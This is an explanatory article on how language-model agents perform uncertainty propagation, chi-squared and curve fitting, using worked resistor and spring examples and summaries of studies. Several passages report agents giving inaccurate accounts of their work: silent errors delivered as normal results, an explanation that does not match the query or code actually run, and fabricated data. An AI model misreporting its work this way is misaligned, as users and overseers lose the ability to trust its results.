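# How well language models carry out error propagation, chi-squared fitting and other quantitative data analysis

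## What a quantitative data analysis involves

Quantitative data analysis uses measurements to calculate quantities such as the resistance of a component or the half-life of an isotope. In the physical sciences, the calculated value comes with an uncertainty, written after a ± sign, which indicates how far off the value could reasonably be. A measured value with its uncertainty is the most common form of a measurement result, according to the *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the international reference on the subject.

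Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write a program, run it and read its output, so people give them a data file and ask for the final number. Whoever receives that number has to decide whether to accept it, which is easier if they know the steps that produced it and how each can go wrong.

### From readings to a quoted value

In an invented but ordinary example, a student wants to measure the resistance of a resistor. She sends five currents through it, from 1 to 5 milliamperes, and reads the voltage nine times at each. Her voltmeter does not show exactly zero when the current is off, so before each setting she also takes nine readings with no current and subtracts their mean.

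The student first attaches a standard uncertainty, which is a standard deviation for the value, to each mean. Nine readings with a scatter of s = 2.1 millivolts give a mean with standard uncertainty s/√n = 2.1/√9 = 0.7 millivolts. JCGM (2008), the part of the guide that sets out the basic method, calls this a Type A evaluation, meaning one based on repeated observations. A Type B evaluation draws on anything else, such as a calibration certificate, a manufacturer's specification, a handbook or experience. For example, the certificate for the student's voltmeter gives its scale as accurate to 1% at two standard deviations, so the standard uncertainty of the scale is half that, 0.5%. This will matter later because an error in the scale shifts every reading in the same proportion.

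Next comes error propagation, which means calculating the uncertainty of a derived quantity from those of its inputs. If y = f(x₁, …, x_N) and the errors of the inputs are independent, the rule is

u²(y) = Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)² u²(xᵢ)

where u stands for standard uncertainty and each derivative measures how strongly y responds to one input. For the difference of two voltages the derivatives are +1 and −1. Their squares are both 1, and the uncertainty of the difference comes to √(0.7² + 0.7²), or about 1.0 millivolt.

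Often the errors are not independent. Covariance, written u(xᵢ, xⱼ), measures how far the errors of two quantities vary together, and the full rule has a second sum, which runs once over every pair of inputs:

u²(y) = Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)² u²(xᵢ) + 2 Σ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(∂f/∂xⱼ) u(xᵢ, xⱼ)

When two readings share a drift, the extra term is negative for their difference, which makes the result more precise, and positive for their sum, which makes it less precise. In one of JCGM's examples, an analyst who forgets the term reports about a third of the correct uncertainty. A covariance matrix holds the squared uncertainties on its diagonal and the covariances off it. Both rules treat f as a straight line across the width of the uncertainties. Where f curves too much for that, analysts use the Monte Carlo method, which the National Physical Laboratory's *Data science for the SI* describes as the extension for non-linear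 models. They draw many random sets of inputs, put each through f, and look at the spread of the answers.

The student now has five voltages: 101.2, 200.5, 302.6, 401.4 and 502.3 millivolts, each ± 1.0. She expects a straight line, V = V₀ + RI, where R is the resistance and V₀ is any offset that survived the subtraction. Weighted least squares finds the R and V₀ that make chi-squared as small as possible:

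χ² = Σᵢ (yᵢ − μᵢ)² / σᵢ²

Here yᵢ is a measured value, μᵢ is the model's prediction for it and σᵢ is its standard uncertainty, so more precise points have more influence on the fitted line. *Statistics* (Cowan and Lista, 2025), a chapter of the Particle Data Group's standard review for particle physicists, also gives the version for correlated points, χ² = (y − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (y − μ), which replaces the separate weights with the inverse of the covariance matrix C. Her fit gives R = 100.31 ± 0.32 ohms and an offset compatible with zero.

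The student can use the minimum χ², which is 1.9, to check whether the line describes her data. Five points minus two fitted parameters leaves three degrees of freedom, and the reduced chi-squared, χ² divided by the degrees of freedom, is 0.65. It should be near 1 when the model and the uncertainties are right, though it can vary widely with so few points. The p-value is the probability, if the model is right, of data disagreeing with it at least as much as hers do. Hers is 0.59, which is no cause for worry. Cowan and Lista warn that the standard deviations from a fit assume that the model and the σᵢ are correct, so a bad fit can still come with small error bars. If the student had underestimated her σᵢ, χ² would have been larger and the uncertainty on R smaller.

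She still has to include the uncertainty in the voltmeter's scale. This is a systematic uncertainty, which comes from calibration, method or assumptions and is not reduced by taking more readings. Here it is half a per cent of R, or 0.50 ohms. Chi-squared does not detect it, because a wrong scale tilts the line and leaves the fit exactly as good as before. Combining 0.32 and 0.50 in quadrature (squaring each, adding them and taking the square root) gives 0.59, so she reports 100.3 ± 0.6 ohms.

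Suppose the maker of the resistor quotes 101.5 ± 0.3. The pull is the difference between a result and a reference value, divided by the uncertainty of that difference:

pull = (y − y_ref) / √(u²(y) + u²(y_ref))

for independent values. It comes to −1.8, which happens often enough by chance. Without the calibration term it would have been −2.7, and the student might have gone looking for a fault in the resistor.

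### What an agent does with the same task

An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, here mainly a program that runs the code it writes. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) documents the parts of an agent by building a minimal one, whose central loop takes 18 lines. On each pass, the surrounding software sends the model its instructions, the task and a record of the steps so far, because the model retains nothing between requests. The model replies by requesting a tool. The software runs the tool, adds the output to the record and repeats the process until the model signals that the task is finished or the loop reaches its limit. Valente's agent edits software, but *DSGym* (2026), a framework for testing and training data-science agents, uses the same cycle, in which the model reasons, writes Python and receives the printed output until it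 gives an answer.

Agents tend to look at the data first. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) classified the steps of many runs and found that 85% of those in the first tenth of a run were data inspection. This is partly good practice, but 97.9% of the agents had also run an analysis before they wrote any script to a file. The paper describes this as a severe form of data snooping, which means choosing a method after seeing what results the data give. An ordinary p-value assumes that the choice of test did not depend on the data.

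Running code gets rid of the arithmetic mistakes that language models used to make. Reed, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics*, list invented numbers and misjudged quantitative comparisons among the known failings of language models, and they require every numerical claim to trace back to executed code. Python evaluates √(0.7² + 0.7²) correctly every time, but it evaluates an expression that doesn't belong in the analysis just as reliably. The analyses below all use the student's five voltages and run without an error message.

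| What the analysis does | Resistance (ohms) | χ² / degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the steps above | 100.3 ± 0.6 | 1.9 / 3 |
| Wrong formula: adds the two 0.7 mV uncertainties directly | 100.3 ± 0.7 | 1.0 / 3 |
| Wrong weights: uses the scatter of single readings for each mean | 100.3 ± 1.1 | 0.2 / 3 |
| Different model: forces the line through zero | 100.5 ± 0.5 | 2.3 / 4 |
| Omits the voltmeter's calibration | 100.3 ± 0.3 | 1.9 / 3 |

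Only the wrong weights give much sign of a problem in the results, since a χ² as low as 0.2 with three degrees of freedom occurs by chance about one time in forty. The line through zero might even be the better analysis, depending on whether subtracting the zero reading removes the voltmeter's whole offset, which the data file doesn't record. JCGM makes the general point that the evaluation of uncertainty is "neither a routine task nor a purely mathematical one".

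A model can also misinterpret correct output. Fitting routines commonly return a covariance matrix, whose diagonal holds squared uncertainties. An agent that omits the square root will report the uncertainty on the student's fit as ± 0.1 instead of ± 0.3. It may also report the p-value of 0.59 as a 59% chance that the straight line is true, an interpretation Cowan and Lista rule out because a p-value is not the probability of a hypothesis.

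There is some evidence that strong agents now fail more through poor judgement than through errors of execution. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 56 tasks that physicists had drawn from their own research. Every model attempted each task three times, and none passed more than 46 of its 168 attempts. Physicists who reviewed the attempts of one leading model, GPT-6 Astra, attributed its failures mainly to insufficiently rigorous reasoning and limited expert intuition, and less to gaps in physics knowledge or errors of execution. The tasks were whole research projects, each ending in a manuscript, so the kind of failure is more relevant here than the pass rate, which is weak evidence of how well a model would do a five-point fit.

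### Errors that stop the program and errors that do not

*Unreliable in Practice?* (2026), a study of errors in model-written code, distinguishes code that fails to compile, crashes while running, returns a wrong result, or takes too much time or memory. A crash is easier to handle than a wrong result because it produces a message the agent can act on. *SciDataCopilot* (2026), a system that prepares scientific data, handles crashes in a typical way. It captures the error trace and feeds it back so that the model can repair the code, and after repeated failures it writes a report on what went wrong. The user loses time but does not get a false number, unless the repair makes the message disappear by changing the analysis, for instance by deleting the rows that caused the crash.

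Some errors neither stop the code nor appear in the model's report. Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) call these "silent errors" in *Fail Loudly*. They ran DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly verifies its own plan, on 1,054 data-analysis tasks, and it scored zero on 580. In 405 of those 580 (70%), it delivered a normal-looking but incorrect result and reported no failure. It delivered nothing on only 84 tasks. One task called for two top-five rankings side by side, but the agent merged them with no rule for pairing the rows and produced a table of 25 rows. On another, a join between two tables ran without an error but lost a year of data. The system used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an inexpensive model, and few of the tasks resemble a fit with error bars, so the 70% figure will not carry over to a leading model in a physics laboratory. Silent errors will probably still outnumber visible failures there,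 because an agent working in a loop can see and fix a crash but gets no comparable signal when a number is wrong.

Reading the model's explanation is a weaker check than it seems. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026), which covers business and clinical databases, describes a case in which an agent writes that it excluded trial accounts, but the query it ran includes them. According to the paper, such failures "look like normal completions".

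Unflagged errors do more harm in work with uncertainties than elsewhere because they are harder to notice. An experienced reader may notice a resistance that is wrong by a factor of ten, but hardly anyone knows beforehand whether an error bar should be 0.3 or 0.6, even though that choice made the difference between a pull of −2.7 and one of −1.8. JCGM states that measures of uncertainty do not account for blunders in recording or analysing data, and that small blunders can pass for random variation. Automatic checking is also limited. Reed and colleagues point out that mathematicians have proof checkers and programmers have test suites, but a model of a physical system usually contains approximations that only measurement and judgement can test. The extreme case is fabricated data, values that the agent made up and presents as computed or measured.

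### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about agents' performance comes from four kinds of study, which answer different questions. Exercises with known answers, like those Yan and colleagues used, give an error rate, but only on problems chosen because they have one right answer. Reproducing a published result tests every step of the analysis. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, March 2026) did this with 30 physics papers, and the best agent scored 78% for understanding the method but 21% for the accuracy of its data. Questions about methods alone would not have revealed that gap. A mismatch with the published result is harder to interpret if the original paper omits some of its choices.

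Case reports on real data, such as the six from Reed and colleagues' laboratory, show what an agent can do under expert direction with noisy instruments and no answer key, but not how often it fails. Repeating an analysis measures how much the result varies from run to run. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), independent runs with the same data and hypothesis often reached opposite conclusions about whether the data supported the hypothesis. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) had 150 agents test six hypotheses about a stock-market fund on one shared dataset. The spread between runs does not show which of them is right, and runs can agree because they all make the same mistake.

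## Propagating measurement uncertainties

Error propagation starts from an equation, called the measurement model, that gives the wanted quantity in terms of the measured ones. The official worked examples from BIPM, the intergovernmental bureau for weights and measures, set out this model before evaluating any uncertainty. For example, a spring constant k, the force needed per metre of stretch, can be measured by hanging a mass m from the spring. The model is k = mg/x, where x is the extension and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s².

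The next step is to differentiate. The derivative of k with respect to m is g/x, and with respect to x it is −mg/x². Putting both into the rule for independent inputs and dividing by k² gives

(u(k)/k)² = (u(m)/m)² + (u(x)/x)²

so relative uncertainties add in quadrature when a formula only multiplies and divides. If m and x each have an uncertainty of 2%, k has one of 2.8%.

Timing the mass as it bounces also gives k. The period is T = 2π√(m/k), so k = 4π²m/T². Because T is squared, the relative effect of a timing error doubles, and the period contributes (2u(T)/T)² to the squared relative uncertainty in k. The coefficient is 2 because the same error enters twice. Treating T² as the product of two independent timings would wrongly give √2.

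An analyst can check the algebra by shifting each input in turn by its standard uncertainty and recording how much the result changes. If the inputs are independent and the function is nearly linear over those shifts, the sum of the squared changes will be close to the variance calculated from the derivatives.

### Inputs that share an error

Quadrature fails when the inputs come from the same fit. Suppose an agent fits a line y = a + bx, reports an intercept of 2.0 ± 0.5 and a slope of 1.0 ± 0.1, and then predicts y = 12 at x = 10. The derivatives of y with respect to the intercept and slope are 1 and 10, so if the two errors were independent, the uncertainty in the prediction would be √(0.5² + 10² × 0.1²), or 1.12.

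They are not independent. In this example the correlation, which is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard uncertainties, is −0.9. The covariance is therefore −0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = −0.045, and the full rule gives

u²(y) = 0.25 + 1.00 + 2 × 10 × (−0.045) = 0.35

or an uncertainty of 0.59, about half the other figure. The data hold the line most firmly near their centre, and it can pivot there, so a slope that is too steep goes with an intercept that is too low. At x = 10 the two errors partly cancel. At x = 4.5 they cancel most fully, and the uncertainty is 0.22, where the independent formula gives 0.67.

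Ignoring the correlation can also understate the uncertainty, so it is not a cautious choice. The same line crosses zero at x = −a/b = −2.0, where the covariance term is positive. The correct uncertainty in the crossing point is 0.69, but ignoring the correlation gives 0.54.

The covariance matrix from the fit gives the correlation between a and b, but an agent loses it by copying only "2.0 ± 0.5" and "1.0 ± 0.1" into a summary and starting its next calculation from there. Nothing about the two numbers shows that anything is missing. One remedy is to measure x from the point where the line is best determined, writing y = a′ + b(x − 4.5). The errors of a′ and b are then uncorrelated, so they can be combined in quadrature.

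### Functions that curve

The formula for k is not always close enough to linear for the derivative method to be accurate. A mass of 0.1 kg stretches a typical teaching spring by only 19 mm, and a student using a metre rule might measure that with an uncertainty of 5 mm. If we ignore the much smaller uncertainty in the mass, the derivative formula gives k = 51.6 ± 13.6 newtons per metre (N/m), a range from 38 to 65.

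A Monte Carlo program draws, say, 100,000 values of x from a normal distribution centred on 19 mm with a standard deviation of 5 mm, calculates k for each, and sorts the results. The middle 68% run from 41 to 70. The interval is lopsided because a decrease in extension raises k more than an equal increase lowers it. The difference from the linear method is even greater at 95%, where the Monte Carlo interval is 34 to 107 and the linear one is 25 to 78.

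Even a Monte Carlo calculation can go wrong when it summarises its draws. The normal distribution gives x a small chance of being close to zero, where k becomes very large, and the standard deviation of 1/x is mathematically infinite. The standard deviation of the draws therefore changes from run to run and does not settle down with more draws, whereas the percentiles are stable. The program also has to draw correlated inputs jointly, using their covariance matrix, because drawing the intercept and slope separately just reproduces the 1.12.

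The linear method is good enough if adding and subtracting the uncertainty change the result by about the same amount. Here, adding 5 mm to the extension lowers k by 10.8, while subtracting 5 mm raises it by 18.4, so the linear method is not good enough.

### The spring-constant test of 2023

In *Data Dialogue with ChatGPT*, Low and Kalender (2023) gave GPT-4 the instruction sheet for a first-year laboratory activity that normally takes a student nine hours. Students have to find a spring constant both from hanging masses and from timed oscillations, propagate the uncertainties and carry out a chi-squared fit. OpenAI had recently added Code Interpreter, a plug-in that let ChatGPT write and run Python.

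They tried three approaches. In the first, meant to mimic a novice, they asked ChatGPT to work on the activity. When it replied that it could not take measurements, they asked it to generate some. It invented data for ten masses and calculated k separately for each, without fitting a line or averaging the values. In the second, they used a more detailed prompt to request simulated data, error bars, a fit and correct propagation, and for the timing method they included the derivative formula. In the third, they uploaded a real student's spreadsheet, explained its columns and named the type of fit they wanted.

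| Approach | k from hanging masses (N/m) | k from timing (N/m) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, simulated data | Separate value for each mass | Separate value for each mass |
| Detailed prompt, simulated data | 52.12 ± 0.65 | 51.37 ± 0.66 |
| Detailed prompt, real student data | 50.86 ± 2.80 | 65.97 ± 0.75 |

ChatGPT used the sheet's value of 51.5 to generate the simulated data, so the agreement between that value and the simulated results is limited evidence that its analysis was sound. The spreadsheet was a fairer test, and ChatGPT's results there were identical to the researchers' own. The values from the spreadsheet's two sheets differ by 5.2 times their combined uncertainty, so if both sheets describe the same spring, at least one of the error bars omits a source of error. ChatGPT noted that the timing data fitted badly, with a reduced chi-squared of 12.32, and suggested systematic errors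 without saying which.

Low and Kalender conclude that output quality depends heavily on how detailed the prompt is. They mark the error propagation as wrong under the simple prompt and right under the other two. Their conclusion is plausible, but the result for each approach comes from essentially one conversation, and they made several further attempts to tune their wording before the detailed prompt. Chance also had a large effect. When they gave four fresh sessions an identical prompt, three produced reasonable results and one gave a spring constant of 36,859.69 N/m. For the timing method, the detailed prompt showed whether ChatGPT could carry out a propagation formula, but not whether it would have chosen the right one.

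The researchers also asked ChatGPT how it had obtained the uncertainty in k from the hanging masses under the detailed prompt. It replied that k is the reciprocal of the gradient G, so u(k) = u(G)/G². This formula is correct, but the code had fitted k directly and taken the square root of the corresponding entry in the covariance matrix, without calculating a gradient. Both methods give the same number here. However, a user who checked the explanation would not have been checking the calculation that the code ran.

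### A missing mass

ChatGPT made the propagation error under the simple prompt, in the hanging-mass method. It had assumed a 2% uncertainty for every mass, so the uncertainty in the force, F = mg, should be 2% of mg. The code instead set it to g × 0.02, leaving out the mass, which gives every force the same uncertainty of 0.196 newtons. The table shows the effect for a spring of 51.5 N/m, with a 2% uncertainty in the extension as well.

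| Mass (kg) | Force uncertainty, correct | Force uncertainty, as coded | u(k), correct (N/m) | u(k), as coded (N/m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 20% | 1.5 | 10.4 |
| 0.4 | 2% | 5% | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 0.8 | 2% | 2.5% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1.0 | 2% | 2% | 1.5 | 1.5 |

ChatGPT drew its masses at random between 0.1 and 0.8 kg, so the force uncertainties could range from 20% down to 2.5%. With the random seed in the published code, the ten masses fall between 0.37 and 0.77 kg, and the uncertainties range from 5.4% down to 2.6%.

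The output shows no sign of the error. The values of k are unaffected because they do not depend on the force uncertainty. The code runs because Python treats g × 0.02 as a plain number, and only a program that tracks units would flag an acceleration used as a force. The results table lists uncertainties for k but none for the force. The values of k are less certain for light loads, as an experimenter would expect, since a fixed reading error matters more for a small extension. The error bars are also too wide, which makes agreement with the expected 51.5 look better.

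ChatGPT also used the same 0.02 as the standard deviation of the noise it added to the simulated extensions. Because the extensions are in metres, this noise was 20 mm on extensions of roughly 70 to 150 mm, far more than the 2% ChatGPT quoted. Comparing the ten values of k might have shown that their scatter was too large for their error bars. But that would have suggested the error bars were too small, when the missing mass had made them too big.

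Changing a mass from 0.100 to 0.102 kg and recomputing the force would have exposed the error, because the force changes by only 0.020 newtons, a tenth of the uncertainty in the code. Monte Carlo propagation would not have exposed it, because it takes the force uncertainty as an input and would have used the same wrong value.

Low and Kalender doubt that novices would notice such errors, and test results support this. Pessôa, Brosseau and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Students' Understanding of Uncertainty in Undergraduate Physics Laboratory Courses*, used a ten-question multiple-choice test that covers error propagation and curve fitting. Students in introductory courses at McGill University scored about as well as random guessing would. In earlier results from the University of British Columbia, graduate students averaged 5.3 and professors 8.0. *How ChatGPT Could Help Educators Teach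 Physics* (2024), a news article from the American Physical Society, describes the spring test more favorably than the paper does, reporting that Kalender called the Python code for the analysis "perfect".

### Error bars drawn but not used

The detailed prompt fixed the missing mass, but the new analysis had a subtler fault. ChatGPT fitted its lines with curve_fit, a standard Python routine that accepts uncertainties in y but not in x, although the simulated data had both. The timing plot showed vertical error bars for the squared period and horizontal ones for the mass, so a reader would naturally assume that the fit used both, but it used only the vertical ones. ChatGPT's reply did not mention this, and the reduced chi-squared it reported also left out the horizontal errors.

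How much this matters depends on the relative size of the two errors. A common approximation is to multiply the x error by the slope of the line, which gives an equivalent y error, and add that to the actual y error in quadrature. In the hanging-mass fit, the forces had an uncertainty of 2% and the extensions 5%, which combine to 5.4%. The quoted uncertainty on k would rise from 0.65 to about 0.70, a difference that would matter to few people.

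The timing fit, however, left out the 5% uncertainty that the researchers had told ChatGPT to assume in each mass. This was the larger of the two errors, since averaging five timings with 5% scatter leaves an uncertainty of 2.2% in the period and 4.5% in its square. Combined in quadrature, the two errors come to 6.7%, which would raise the uncertainty on k from 0.66 to about 1.0. The 0.66 was appropriate for the simulated data, because the code fitted the same error-free masses it had used to generate the periods. But a student who used the code with masses that really were uncertain by 5% would report an uncertainty on k that was a third too small.

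Low and Kalender noticed the problem and specified a different method, orthogonal distance regression, for the real data. This method measures the misfit of each point in both directions, weighting each by its uncertainty. ChatGPT implemented it without difficulty, but only after being asked to use it.

### What has changed with newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the spring test on a model from 2025 or 2026, so any comparison over time is indirect. Recent studies of language models in laboratory courses mostly use the model as a tutor or a grader. In *Design and Implementation of an AI Chatbot*, Majumder, Schweisinger and colleagues describe a pilot in a course on calibrating sensors, where a chatbot explains concepts but declines to answer graded questions. *Generative AI in Higher Education Laboratory Learning* (2026) examines how students used an AI tutor. Neither study measures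 whether a model can propagate an uncertainty.

The closest thing to a test in a teaching laboratory is a study in which a model checked other people's error propagation. Martí, Abreu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the potential of ChatGPT for feedback and evaluation in experimental physics*, had GPT-5.4 grade 57 reports on an experiment in which one student drops a ruler and another catches it. The distance y that the ruler falls gives the reaction time, t = √(2y/g). Because of the square root, the relative uncertainty in t is half that in y, so a fall of 20 ± 1 cm gives 0.202 ± 0.005 seconds.

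The researchers classified 820 of the model's comments on the students' data analysis. They judged 84% correct, 5% reasonable but superficial and 10% invalid. In one invalid comment, the model missed a square root in the student's formula and wrote that the student had divided the standard deviation by N. This error, like many of the others, may well have come from converting the PDF to text rather than from a gap in the model's knowledge of statistics. The cause makes little difference to someone relying on the comment. The model reported trouble reading the evidence in fewer than half of the invalid cases, and the researchers had to identify the problem in the rest from the original report. A follow-up paper, *AI-Assisted Assessment of Experimental Physics Laboratory Reports* (Abreu, Stari and Martí, 2026), advises teachers to prioritise calculations, units, graphs and uncertainties when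 they review such feedback.

Models have clearly improved since 2023 on tests in which they do the analysis themselves. *CME-SpectrumBench* (2026) tests how well models extract quantities from noisy experimental spectra, and finds that the best models available in May 2026 rivalled handwritten code when they had a Python interpreter. However, it scores only the extracted value, giving half marks to an answer that is off by one typical experimental standard deviation. A model could therefore score very well even if every uncertainty it reported were wrong.

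*Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (Cai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on both taking measurements and analysing them. The researchers rebuilt 37 condensed-matter experiments as virtual instruments and ran ten combinations of model and software on them. Agents met 70–83% of the criteria for taking measurements but only 28–46% of those for analysis, which include choosing the right formula and extracting numerical values. When the researchers gave agents clean data instead of having them take measurements, the best analysis score rose to 81%. Much of the weakness therefore came from doing the analysis at the end of a long session with instruments, possibly on poorly taken data. The models tested, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-codex, are older than the current ones.

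Propagating uncertainties is easier for a model when the data come in a spreadsheet with labelled columns, as in the spring study. An agent's analysis deserves closer checking when the agent has also operated the instrument, even if the measurement went smoothly.

The strongest evidence on current models comes from particle physics. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Analysis of CMS Open Data*, supervised OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, as it remeasured how often proton and lead collisions produce a particle called the J/ψ. They warn that an unguided agent may add correlated variations in quadrature as if they were independent, or silently assign zero uncertainty to a source for which it has no calibration. These mistakes are different in kind from a missing factor of m. A computer can take derivatives, but deciding which errors are shared, or which are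 missing from the list, takes knowledge of the experiment. The paper gives no rate for these mistakes, so it's unclear how often a user should expect them.

One of their fits shows how a covariance matrix can give a wrong uncertainty. The size of a background component had gone to zero, so its decay constant, another parameter in the fit, no longer affected the result. The matrix became singular (it had no inverse), and the uncertainty reported for the number of J/ψ particles was artificially small. Removing the empty component restored a proper uncertainty of about 18 on a yield of 256. The yield itself changed by less than 0.01, so there had been no sign of the problem in the central value. An automated check caught it; the physicists' instructions had required the agent to test every covariance matrix.

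Without such a check, an agent may have nothing to react to. *Autonomous adaptive spectral analysis with an LLM agent for self-driving laboratories* (2026) describes an agent that supervises a fixed analysis script and decides whether to accept its result, adjust the fit within set limits or return no value. In every case that needed the agent, the script had failed to produce a number. The paper states that it does not establish whether the agent would recognise a physically inappropriate result from an analysis that finishes normally, as the spring code with its missing mass did.

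## Fitting a curve to data

An agent can fit a curve with one line of code. It passes a formula and two columns of numbers to curve_fit, the routine ChatGPT used for the spring, and gets back the best-fit parameters and their covariance matrix. The fit involves choices about the model, the weights, errors in x, the range of data, the starting values, bounds on the parameters, the optimiser and the source of the error bars. If the agent ignores most of these, it gets the defaults of SciPy, the Python library that contains curve_fit, and nothing in the output shows that there was a choice.

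### The model

The meaning of a fitted parameter depends on the formula being fitted. If the formula leaves out a relevant term, the other parameters shift to compensate, often with little effect on the quality of the fit.

*From Data to Theory* (Alfred and Sundararaghavan, 2026) presents a materials science agent that has to supply the formula itself. The agent loads the data, prompts GPT-4 or GPT-5 for the governing equation, turns the answer into code and tests it on sample inputs. It then fits the parameters by least squares, calculates measures of fit, draws plots and exports the result. The software contains no stock equation, so a run stops if the model cannot produce one that works. The paper gives an outcome for each task but no success rates over repeated runs.

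| Task | Test data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hall–Petch equation (strength of a metal against grain size) | 13 measurements on a magnesium alloy | Both models recalled the equation and finished the fit |
| Paris law (growth of fatigue cracks) | 40 measurements on a titanium alloy | Both models recalled the equation and finished the fit |
| Kuhn equation (energy gap of chain molecules), from memory | Computed gaps for chains of 6 to 16 rings | Both finished, but neither recalled the full equation |
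| Kuhn equation, from a research paper | Same | Both finished, but only GPT-5 extracted the full equation |
| Kuhn equation for stretched molecules, with no accepted form | Computed gaps under strain | Formulas varied from run to run, and some runs produced none |

With the full Kuhn equation, GPT-5 found an energy gap of 1.619 electronvolts for an infinitely long chain. GPT-4 omitted a term and found 1.600 electronvolts. R², the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for, was 0.9770 for the full equation and 0.9764 for the shortened one, so the fit gave no reason to prefer either. The paper also lists two different R² values, 0.9764 and 0.9712, for the formula GPT-4 extracted and the one GPT-5 recalled from memory, although the two formulas are identical. At least one of those values probably belongs to a different formula.

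One of the successful runs also contains an error, though the paper classes it as free of failures. The magnesium alloy had grains 3 to 23 micrometres (μm) across, but the agent's log lists them as 0.00 to 0.02 μm, so the file almost certainly gave the sizes in millimetres. The curve still fits well, with an R² of 0.95, but the agent reported the strengthening coefficient as 9.48 MPa·μm^½, when it should be about 300 in those units. With the reported value, the equation predicts a strength of 44 MPa for a grain size of 3 μm, while the strongest sample measured 202 MPa.

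Choosing a formula and estimating its parameters are separate skills. To measure each, *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026) replaced the language model's work with a numerical method one step at a time. It used simulated problems from four benchmarks, covering enzyme reactions, ecological and statistical processes, forces, and altered physical laws. In each of 217 runs, the researchers collected 20 observations and listed 12 candidate formulas, 11 proposed by Claude Opus 5.5 and the true one, which they added themselves.

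The numerical method for choosing a formula calculates its evidence, which is the probability of the data averaged over the parameter values considered plausible beforehand:

Z = ∫ π(θ) L(θ) dθ

π(θ) is the prior probability of the parameters θ, and L(θ) is the probability of the data given those parameters. A very flexible formula may have a high L for some parameter values, but its average L is low because most values fit badly. The table gives squared prediction error at new points, relative to a language model that predicts directly without choosing a formula.

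| Choice of formula | Parameter estimates | Relative error | True formula chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.00 | Not applicable |
| Language model | Language model | 0.61 | 172 of 217 (79.3%) |
| Language model | Numerical | 0.37 | 172 of 217 (79.3%) |
| Evidence | Numerical | 0.21 | 184 of 217 (84.8%) |

Each replacement cut the error by about 40%. The last row matters most for an agent that calls a fitting routine, because the agent already has numerical estimates. Such an agent would probably gain from fitting several formulas and comparing them numerically. The improvement is uneven. Evidence raised the number of correct choices from 5 to 17 out of 27 on the ecological and statistical problems, and from 15 to 25 out of 30 on forces, but lowered it from 63 to 55 out of 70 on altered physical laws. Numerical fitting also didn't help when the formula was badly chosen. It made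 the predictions about 60% worse on the ecological and statistical problems, where the language model had usually chosen the wrong formula.

The true formula was always on the list, so the experiment doesn't show how often a language model would have proposed it. *Iterated Agent for Symbolic Regression* (Song, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 120 physics equations. Language models proposed formulas, software scored each by its reduced chi-squared, and the models then revised the best ones. The system recovered 82.5% of the equations from clean data and 71.7% when the noise was a tenth of the signal. PySR, a conventional search program, recovered 48.3% and 25.8%. The language models were given the names and units of the variables, and many of these textbook equations were probably in their training data, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the system would recover unfamiliar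 laws.

### Weights and errors in x

Weighted least squares weights each squared residual by 1/σ², but fitting programs take this information in different forms. The curve_fit routine takes σ, polyfit from the NumPy library takes 1/σ, and the odrpack package takes 1/σ². If an agent passes 1/σ² to curve_fit, the least certain points get the most weight. A point with twice the uncertainty of its neighbours then counts sixteen times as much as they do, when it should count a quarter as much. The code still runs normally because any positive numbers are valid input.

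Taking logarithms changes the weights as well. An unweighted fit to log y assumes the same percentage error at every point, while an unweighted fit to y assumes the same absolute error, so the largest values dominate. In the Paris law task, the fitted growth rates differ by a factor of more than a thousand, so the slowest rates have almost no influence on the fit unless the analyst uses logarithms or weights.

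Ordinary least squares treats the x values as exact. Random errors in x add to the uncertainty, as they did in the spring fit, and they also flatten the fitted line. If the true x values have standard deviation s and the errors have standard deviation σₓ, an unweighted fit multiplies the slope by roughly s²/(s² + σₓ²). When σₓ is a third of s, this lowers the slope by about 10%. Taking more data shrinks the error bar without removing the bias, so the biased slope looks more certain.

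A poor fit sometimes reveals that the x errors were left out. In *scipy.odr*, a 2012 mailing-list thread, Markus Baden described a quadratic fit to data whose x errors were much larger than the y errors. The reduced chi-squared was far above 1 when the fit ignored the x errors, but the points fell nicely on the curve once they were included. The fitted parameters were similar either way.

Baden included the x errors with orthogonal distance regression, the method Low and Kalender had requested for the real spring data. Agents that learned the method from older code will soon need to use different code, because SciPy has deprecated its module for it, scipy.odr, and will remove it in version 1.19. The recommended replacement is odrpack, which requires users to convert error bars to weights themselves, while scipy.odr accepts error bars directly.

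### Range, starting values, bounds and optimiser

The Paris law describes only the steady phase of crack growth, so the materials-science agent had to decide which of its 40 points to fit. Its selection tool looked for slopes between 2 and 4 on a log-log plot and kept 29 points. The fitted exponent, which is the slope on that plot, was 3.26. Alfred and Sundararaghavan note that this is in the expected range, but selecting points by slope made that result almost inevitable.

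Starting values matter when chi-squared has more than one minimum. A straight-line fit has only one, so any starting values will work. A fit to an oscillating curve can have dozens, and if the true frequency is 5 cycles per second, a search that starts at 1 will usually settle on the wrong minimum. According to the documentation for SciPy's *curve_fit*, the routine starts every parameter at 1 unless the user supplies other values, and it looks only for a local minimum. It raises an error if the search fails to converge, but not if it converges to the wrong minimum.

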